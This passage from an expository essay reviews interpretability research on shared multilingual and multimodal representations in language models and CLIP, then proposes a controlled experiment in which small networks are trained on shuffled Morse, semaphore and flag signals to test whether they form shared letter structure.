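If two translations of a paragraph each activate 100 features and have 50 in common, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Translations shared few features in the first and last layers and more in the middle ones. They shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the difference between the models was especially large when Chinese was paired with English or French.

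The comparison with Chinese is important because English and French share an alphabet and many similar spellings. A network that responded only to letter strings would show some overlap between English and French, but much less between either language and Chinese.

This method gives only an approximate view of the model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. But other methods also find shared features. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) identifies features for grammatical number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B that are active in many languages. Removing only these multilingual features reduced the accuracy of classifiers for the same properties to near chance.

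*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained on different mixtures of languages developed shared representations even when neither English nor any other language was dominant. The shared features therefore need not be English features that other languages borrow, even though English is often the largest part of a model's training text. However, features for the concept "large" in Claude 3.5 Haiku often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations, so English still acts as a kind of default.

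### Moving an operation between languages

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the "antonym" features in each of the three languages with "synonym" features from an English prompt. The model now produced a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language. The new features needed about four times their normal strength to have this effect in every language, and the researchers used six times. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with English features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language.

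"Opposite of" is a relation between words, so this experiment comes closer to testing structural roles than swapping one concept for another does. But it doesn't show how the model gets from "small" to "large". The model could apply a general operation to every adjective or have stored each pair of opposites separately.

For addition, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses stored answers. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the sum is near 92 and separately works out the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to an answer ending in 5, as in a memorised addition table.

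The same feature is active in texts that contain no plus sign. In one, the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, and the model predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had reused a stored answer in a very different setting, as a network with shared clusters could do between two codes.

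### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a language model brings inputs with similar meanings close together in its middle layers, whatever language or medium they come in. They name this common space after a hub that some neuroscientists believe connects the senses in the human brain. Their main test compares three inputs:

sim(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)) > sim(*h*(*x*), *h*(*u*)),

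where *x* is, for example, an English sentence, *y* its Chinese translation and *u* an unrelated Chinese sentence. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the activation vectors. On 5,260 pairs of sentences, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences in four models, and the difference was largest in the middle layers.

Two codes can also pass this test when they form separate clusters. Suppose the Morse K lies at (1, 0), the flag K at (1, 5) and the flag M at (3, 5). The Morse K is 5 away from the flag K and about 5.4 from the flag M, so it is closer to the matching flag even though a wide gap separates the codes.

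A second method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector to find the most likely word. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the logit lens assigned a higher probability to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word from about layer 17 until layer 31. The pattern was reversed in Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese text. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, had no clear intermediate language, but it still represented translations with similar vectors.

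Images gave similar results in models that process pictures and text in the same layers. Wu and colleagues gave Chameleon pictures with two colours and replaced the states for one colour with a vector for the name of a third. They counted a trial as successful only if the model named both the new colour and the unchanged one, which ruled out a general bias towards the new word. At the best layer, over 80% of the 48 trials succeeded. The later layers could therefore use a colour from a word as if it had come from the picture.

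### Numerals and number words

Wu and colleagues compared two notations for numbers, such as "5+3" and "five plus three", in the experiment of theirs that most resembles Morse and flags. Exact translations had similar vectors, which is unsurprising because the vectors for "5" and "five" are already similar before the first layer. Expressions with different numbers but the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", also had more similar vectors than expressions with different values.

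Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents the value, but a model that represented only the approximate size of the first number could show the same pattern without adding anything. In their additions, the second number has only one digit, so the first numbers of two additions with the same sum can differ by at most 8, while those of additions with different sums can differ by much more. Comparing same-sum pairs with different-sum pairs whose numbers are equally similar would show which explanation is right.

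They also changed the model's answer to expressions such as "4=1+", which it would normally continue with "3". At the plus sign, they added the difference between the model's states for "two" and "three" in English sentences. In the best case, the model wrote a number that was one too small and then corrected the sum, as in "4=1+2+1", in 90% or more of 846 expressions. The correction is less informative than the wrong number, because by then the model could read the 2 in its own text.

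This is good evidence that later layers can use a number from either notation, but weaker evidence about the order of the numbers, because the vector seems to have been specific to the two numbers involved. A test of shared structure would check whether the step from "seven" to "eight" also turns 3 into 4.

### The gap between images and captions

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in clearly separate regions, although training compares them. This doesn't conflict with the Spider-Man unit, because a photograph of Spider-Man and a picture of the word "spider" both go through the image encoder, while a typed caption goes through the text encoder.

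The training method helps explain how such a gap can last. For an image vector *x*ᵢ and the caption vectors *y*ⱼ in a batch, the error is

−log [exp(*x*ᵢ·*y*ᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(*x*ᵢ·*y*ⱼ/τ)],

where all vectors have length 1 and the temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. There is a matching error for choosing the image that belongs to a caption. Both errors are small when the right pair scores higher than the wrong ones, even if its score is low.

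Suppose every image vector gets an extra coordinate of 0.6 and every caption vector gets one of −0.6, while the other coordinates shrink to 0.8 of their size to keep the lengths at 1. If the product of an image and a caption was *s*, it is now 0.64*s* − 0.36. Subtracting 0.36 from every score doesn't affect the error, and lowering the temperature to 0.64 of its old value cancels the scaling. The similarity of a matching image and caption can therefore fall from 1 to 0.28 without changing the error. The shared clusters have become two parallel arrangements, and the training measure doesn't favour one structure over the other.

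Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between image and text vectors. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the random starting weights, which confine each encoder's vectors to a narrow cone, and found that training keeps the two cones apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including mismatched pairs, too little training, and differences between the information in images and captions. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that removed several suspected causes, including separate starting cones, and still produced a gap. The paper attributes the gap to contrastive training itself rather than to any difference between images and text.

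If that is right, two encoders for the same medium could also develop a gap. A network with one encoder for Morse and another for flags might keep the codes apart because of how it was trained, even if it had learned everything they have in common.

Researchers have tried to close the gap between image and text vectors after training by shifting one set or deleting the few dimensions that separate the two. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reports that both methods can make the model perform worse. Moving the vectors may also disturb their other relations, so this result doesn't prove that CLIP uses the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes CLIP-type models as often having a pronounced gap, with image and text vectors that are comparable but not mixed.

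### Who did what to whom

In "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", Eleanor is the agent and Evelyn is the recipient. If the names are swapped, so are their roles, which shows that the roles don't depend on the nouns themselves. Wu and colleagues compared English sentences like this one with formulas that state the roles explicitly, such as "sell.agent = Eleanor" in simplified form.

A sentence and its formula share many words, which could make their vectors similar even if the model did not represent roles. The researchers therefore compared each of 2,233 sentences with its correct formula and with a formula that had the same words but the wrong roles, because the two names were swapped. The correct formula was more similar to the sentence than the swapped one, even after the researchers shuffled the order of its parts. In BLOOM, however, the result was barely better than chance.

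This control makes the experiment more informative about roles than the translation experiment, because a network that only recognised Eleanor and Evelyn in both notations would fail it. However, the researchers didn't change the model's states here, so the experiment shows that a correspondence exists but doesn't show that the model uses it.

### A grid of words in the prompt

In ordinary text, the role of a word like "apple" comes partly from its meaning, so the two are hard to separate. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, separated them by assigning roles at random. They placed unrelated words on a square grid and generated a long sequence by moving from each word to a random neighbour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only this sequence, and it had to predict a word that could come next.

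To see how the model represented the grid, the researchers averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 words of the sequence and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough text, the plotted words formed a grid. In another experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, where the prompt had put them. Neither spelling nor ordinary meaning can explain this, because the researchers had chosen the positions at random.

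They measured the fit by adding up the squared distances between neighbours:

*E* = Σ |*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ|².

Suppose the links are J–K, K–L and L–M. If the letters lie in the order J, K, L, M at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, *E* is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. In the order K, M, J, L, *E* is 4 + 9 + 4 = 17. *E* would also be zero if all the words had the same vector, but the plots and the model's correct predictions rule that out. As the text grew longer, *E* fell to its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve rapidly.

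Earlier work had found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in their usual order. When Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in a different order, the usual circle remained in the two directions in which the vectors differed most, and the new ring appeared in the next two. The same word can therefore have a place in two structures at once, and an experimenter who looked only at the first two directions would miss the new ring.

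The grid may have a simpler cause than a representation of the whole structure. An attention head is a part of a language model that copies information from one position in the text to another. An induction circuit uses such heads to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next again. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reports that disabling the heads in these circuits makes the model much worse at the task. It argues that recalling pairs of consecutive words is enough to explain both the model's predictions and the grid.

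A small calculation shows that information about pairs of neighbouring letters could be enough to produce an order. J, K, L and M start on separate axes, all equally far apart. Adding the average of its neighbours' vectors to each letter's vector turns J into (1, 1, 0, 0), K into (½, 1, ½, 0), L into (0, ½, 1, ½) and M into (0, 0, 1, 1). J is now 0.71 from K, 1.58 from L and 2 from M, so the distances from J follow alphabetical order.

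The result is still relevant under this explanation, because being next to a particular word is a role. But a grid-like plot is then weak evidence that the model can navigate the grid.

### Whether a model can use the grid

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models from the Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 families. The words again formed grids and lines. The paper calls such an arrangement inert in a task if the model doesn't use it to respond.

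Even when the models only had to continue the sequence, they did so reliably only if it was part of their own reply. They struggled when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a new reply. The arrangement was as good or slightly better when the sequence was in the user's message, so a good arrangement wasn't enough for a good answer.

In a harder task, the model was given the sequence and then examples of a rule, such as "go from each word to the one two steps below it", and had to apply the rule to a new word. Since the sequence moves only one step at a time, the model couldn't answer by recalling a pair of adjacent words from it. Accuracy was about 40% on a grid of 16 words and mostly lower elsewhere.

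Even 40% accuracy may not reflect much use of the grid. The rule applies to eight words on this grid, and the model saw six examples. If the examples were all different, they used 12 words, and the question used a 13th. A model that guessed among the three remaining words would be right a third of the time.

When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75%, so the models could learn the rule. The researchers also found that the words' vectors matched the grid less well in the examples than in the original sequence, so part of the arrangement had been lost by the time the models had to use it.

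GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, two 2025 model families that write out their reasoning before answering, did better on lines but failed on grids. The Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates. The internal states of these closed models weren't available, so it isn't clear whether they failed to form the grid or failed to use it. Newer models may do better.

Park and colleagues found some evidence that the model uses the arrangement. In a preliminary experiment, changing the words' positions along the main directions of the plot affected the model's predictions. The two findings are compatible, since a model could use the arrangement to predict the next word and still be unable to apply it to a new rule.

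### Variables that any letter can fill

Other experiments use patterns in which the particular letters don't matter. Suppose a prompt contains J L J and Q T Q, followed by K M. The next letter should be K, because both examples follow the pattern ABA. If the examples were J L L and Q T T, the pattern would be ABB and the answer would be M.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps by which Llama-3-70B solves problems of this kind.

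1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace each letter with a variable, based on its relations to the other letters. K becomes A and M becomes B.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the earlier examples to predict the next variable, which is A.
3. In the late layers, retrieval heads look up which letter A stands for in the current group and produce K.

If a head represents variables, its outputs should be similar for J, Q and K when each is A, and different for K as A and K as B. If it represents letters, it should show the opposite pattern. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) compares the distances between outputs in this way for another model, and copies the outputs of heads between ABA and ABB prompts. Three heads in the model's first layer had the expected effect on its answers and behaved like the abstraction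 heads in larger models.

This is more direct evidence about roles than a unit that responds to both a thing and its name. If a Morse K and a flag K share a state, that state might represent just the letter's identity. Letter identity can't explain the state for role A, because different letters share that state and the same letter can have different states in different prompts.

The variables record only which letters in a group are the same, as in the artificial grammars where people could recognise VTTVM from its repetitions alone. We can know that K stands for A without knowing whether K comes before L in the alphabet. A head could also put J, Q and K together because each comes first in its group. The third letters are a better comparison because their position is always the same, but they stand for A under one rule and B under the other.

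## An experiment with Morse, semaphore and flags

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about letters, so it is hard to tell where a shared state came from. A small network trained from scratch on signalling codes would avoid this problem. Networks for reading Morse, semaphore or signal flags already exist, but each seems to handle only one code.

### Networks that read one code

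Dey, Chugg and Beerel (2018), in *Morse Code Datasets for Machine Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial Morse signals for 64 letters, digits and other symbols. Later work often used pictures of Morse. *Noise Adaption Network for Morse Code Image Classification* (2024) describes a system that removes noise from such pictures before classifying them. Abbass, Meda Nagaraja and Kumar (2026), in *Handwritten morse code recognition using convolutional neural networks*, compared five image networks on handwritten Morse. The best was 92.4% to 95.9% accurate across three datasets.

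*ChatFlags* (Huan, 2025) reports almost perfect results on all 26 semaphore letters and a stop signal. An earlier version was trained on some horizontally flipped pictures, so it confused letters whose signals are mirror images. It misclassified the letters in the pairs K and V, B and F, J and P, M and S, and Q and Y almost half the time. *Semaphore Recognition Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports 99% accuracy, but only for the letters A to E as signalled by two people. The test pictures apparently came from the same videos as the training pictures, so the network might do worse with a new signaller. *An implementation of the YOLO algorithm for the recognition of flags* (Krajewski and Czarnowski, 2024) applies a common object-detection method to signal flags.

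A few searches in late 2026 found no study that trained one network on several of these codes, though they were not exhaustive.

Large models can't easily fill the gap, because most of them read unfamiliar codes poorly. Jangra, Gawane and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Braille*, tested models on 215 real images of Braille that spells words letter by letter. Without extra tools, GPT-6.1 Sol transcribed 53.95% of them perfectly, and no other general model exceeded 11.16%. A much smaller model reached 86.98% after training only on artificial images. When trained on an older set of artificial images, the same small model scored 96% on images of that kind but 3.26% on the real ones. Artificial signals are good enough for studying a network's internal states, but high accuracy on them doesn't reliably predict accuracy on photographs.

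### One language in two vocabularies

The closest existing experiments use languages. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. One of BERT's training languages was "Fake-English", which is English written in a vocabulary that shares nothing with the original. Tasks that BERT learned in Fake-English transferred very well to ordinary English. When BERT received only the frequency of each word, it learned almost nothing that worked across languages. Some transfer remained when the words within each sentence were shuffled, which preserves information about which words occur together.

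*Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) made a more extreme change by reversing every sentence in Fake-English. According to the review *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023), reversing or randomizing word order harms transfer significantly more than rearranging sentences to follow another language's order. A network might therefore also treat two signalling codes differently if the letters come in a different order in each.

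### Random signals and equally common letters

The rest of this section describes a proposed experiment that combines controls from the studies of probes, distances, swaps and small networks.

The experimenter first shuffles the signals within each code. K might get dot-dash in Morse, the arm position for T in semaphore and the flag for D, but it keeps its place between J and L. In real semaphore, most alphabetical neighbours are one flag movement apart. Shuffling reduces this to an average of about three of the 25 pairs. Each network gets a new shuffle, so an accidental match in one network is unlikely to recur in the next.

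Dey and colleagues' method can produce the Morse signals by drawing each one in a strip of 64 numbers, with random lengths of 1 to 3 for dots and gaps and 4 to 9 for dashes. A dash-dot-dash can therefore be 11 to 27 numbers long. Drawings of arm positions and flags can vary in size and brightness, but the experimenter must not flip the arm positions.

The networks also need sequences in which each letter has a role. A simple grammar moves round the alphabet, with A following Z. From each letter, the next one is 1, 3 or 8 places further on, with equal probability, so K leads to L, N or S. Exactly three letters can lead to any given letter. If all letters have a frequency of 1/26 at one step, the frequency of each letter at the next step is

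3 × (1/26) × (1/3) = 1/26,

so the letters stay equally common. Frequency analysis then can't identify any of them. Other counts for single letters don't help either, such as how soon a letter tends to return, because moving every letter the same number of places leaves the grammar unchanged.

### Three groups of networks

In each network, the codes have separate first layers but share the later ones. The shared layers identify the letter and, in two of the groups, also predict the vector of the next signal. As in Paccanaro and Hinton's method, a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the correct signal's vector than to the vector of any other signal in the code.

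- **Isolated letters.** The networks learn to name single signals in all three codes and never receive sequences.
- **Common grammar.** The networks learn the same names, and also learn to predict sequences that follow the alphabetical grammar in every code.
- **Different grammars.** The names and the steps of 1, 3 and 8 stay the same, but each code has its own random order of letters. K might lead to L, N or S in Morse and to B, F or X in semaphore.

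In all groups, the networks name signals that appear alone, so they can't guess a letter from its neighbours. Jangra and colleagues scrambled the letters in a quarter of their training texts for a similar reason.

The isolated letters measure the effect of common labels alone. The networks with different grammars have the same labels, letter frequencies and amount of training as those with a common grammar, but the letters that can follow K differ between codes. This control also addresses a weakness of Dienes and colleagues' network, which had to use one core for both vocabularies. If networks of the same size can learn three different grammars, the networks with a common grammar had enough capacity to represent the codes separately. A network that has learned a grammar gives each possible next letter a probability of 1/3, so its average error is log 3, or 1.10. Guessing equally among all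 26 letters gives an error of log 26, or 3.26.

The control networks may also show whether names or roles have more influence. Suppose K has the same place in the Morse order as T has in the semaphore order. A probe trained to recognise Morse K's might pick out the semaphore K's, which have the same name, or the semaphore T's, which have the same role. Hinton's network grouped people by role when it gave Arthur and Emilio similar vectors. Since the grammar is the same starting from any letter, the experimenter would have to try all 26 ways of lining up two codes and allow for having chosen the best match.

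### A fourth code with six labelled letters

The experimenter then freezes the later layers and adds new first layers for a fourth code, such as Braille with its signals shuffled. These layers learn from labelled examples of six letters and from unlabelled sequences of all 26. In the control group, the fourth code has a new order of its own. The main measure is how many of the other 20 letters the network can name. Guessing among those 20 would get one letter right on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time.

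In principle, the sequences and a single label are enough to identify every letter. Suppose the signal for K is labelled. Three signals can follow it, and they must stand for L, N and S. Only the signal for N can also be reached from K in exactly three moves, by way of L and M. The first signal on that route is L, and the remaining follower is S. Repeating this identifies the rest of the alphabet. A sequence of 10,000 signals would contain each of the 78 permitted pairs about 128 times.

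The network doesn't have to work this out explicitly, because training changes the new first layers so that the frozen layers predict the next signal better. The predictions are good when each new signal produces the state for a letter whose followers match the signal's. They would be equally good if every letter were shifted the same number of places round the alphabet, but the six labels rule that out. An unlabelled signal for N then produces the state for N, so the network names it correctly.

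Networks trained on isolated letters should fail this test. They may group each letter's signals from all three codes into one cluster, but they have never learned to connect K with L, N and S, so they can't infer from the sequences which cluster a new signal belongs to.

If some signals were more common than others, a network could pass the test without having learned any of these connections. With English text, for example, a state that reflected only how common a signal is could link the most common new signal to E. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* found frequency almost useless, but it could help more here because a few letters make up much of any English text, whereas a language has thousands of words.

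Even with equal frequencies, a network with separate clusters for each code could pass the test by placing the new code's symbols in the Morse clusters and using the Morse grammar. The experimenter can check for this by training three separate probes, one each for Morse, semaphore and flags. If the new K's lie among both the Morse K's and the flag K's, those two groups must lie together.

A network with shared clusters could also pass by storing a list of each letter's followers, however its clusters were arranged. To distinguish a list from a general rule, the experimenter can also train the network on questions about counting along the alphabet, leaving out the same 65 of the 650 questions in all three codes. Leaving pairs of letters out of the sequences wouldn't work, because if N never followed K in thousands of examples, the network would learn that N can't follow K.

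### What each possibility predicts

The table is for networks trained on the common grammar and the counting questions. It assumes that separate clusters have unrelated arrangements.

| Test | Separate clusters | Shared clusters | Shared structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming new examples in the three codes | High | High | High |
| Naming flags with a probe trained on Morse | 4% | High | High |
| Telling Morse from flags with a probe | High | 50% | 50% |
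| Distances between letters fit a circle | No | No | Yes |
| Next letter for a Morse K after receiving the letter component of a semaphore Q | No clear answer | R, T or Y, if it stores followers | R, T or Y |
| Counting questions left out in every code | 4% | 4% | High |
| Unlabelled letters in the fourth code, named correctly by all three probes | 5% or less | 5%, or high if it stores followers | High |

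The experimenter has to allow for circles on which K isn't next to L, such as the one on which Paccanaro and Hinton's program placed 4 and 8 next to 1. Ignoring mirror images, there are six circles on which each of the 26 letters has its own place and moving to the next letter is always the same rotation. The experimenter correlates the 325 distances between pairs of letters with the distances on each of the six circles and keeps the best result. For a permutation test, the experimenter then shuffles the letter labels 10,000 times, keeping the best of the six results for each shuffle.

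This test applies to one trained network. Comparing the groups requires several networks in each, with different starting weights and shuffles of the signals. With five networks in each group, the chance that every network with a common grammar would outscore every control is 1 in 252 if the grammar makes no difference. With ten in each group, it is 1 in 184,756.

### Results that would be ambiguous

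The probes might find a separate cluster for each code, with the symbols arranged in matching ways. The separate first layers could cause this separation by themselves, as CLIP's two encoders may do for images and text, so the swap from semaphore into Morse would be a more informative test.

Failure on the fourth code would be harder to interpret, because training may have missed the right matching. That seems to have happened with the translation methods that scored 0% on distant languages. To check, the experimenter can first train the new layers with all 26 labels, then remove the labels and continue training on the sequences. If the network predicts the sequences better than it did after the original training, its later layers contained the grammar and the original training failed to connect the new signals to it. If it predicts them no better, there is little reason to think the later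 layers could have supplied the missing names.

The distances might fit none of the six circles even though the network correctly answers the left-out counting questions. The answers would then be better evidence than the distances, because a network can follow a regular rule with a more complicated arrangement than a single circle. If the control networks named the fourth code's unlabelled letters as well as the other networks did, a common grammar could not be the reason, and the experimenter should look for a mistake in the shuffling or some other clue to the names.

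Results might also differ between networks. An average of 50% on the fourth code could mean that every network named half the letters, or that half the networks named them all and the others named none. Lampinen and colleagues found sharing in about 75% of their networks, so a mixed result is quite possible. The experimenter should therefore report every network's score. The experiment could also be repeated with and without weight decay, which helped Melz's network recover missing facts.
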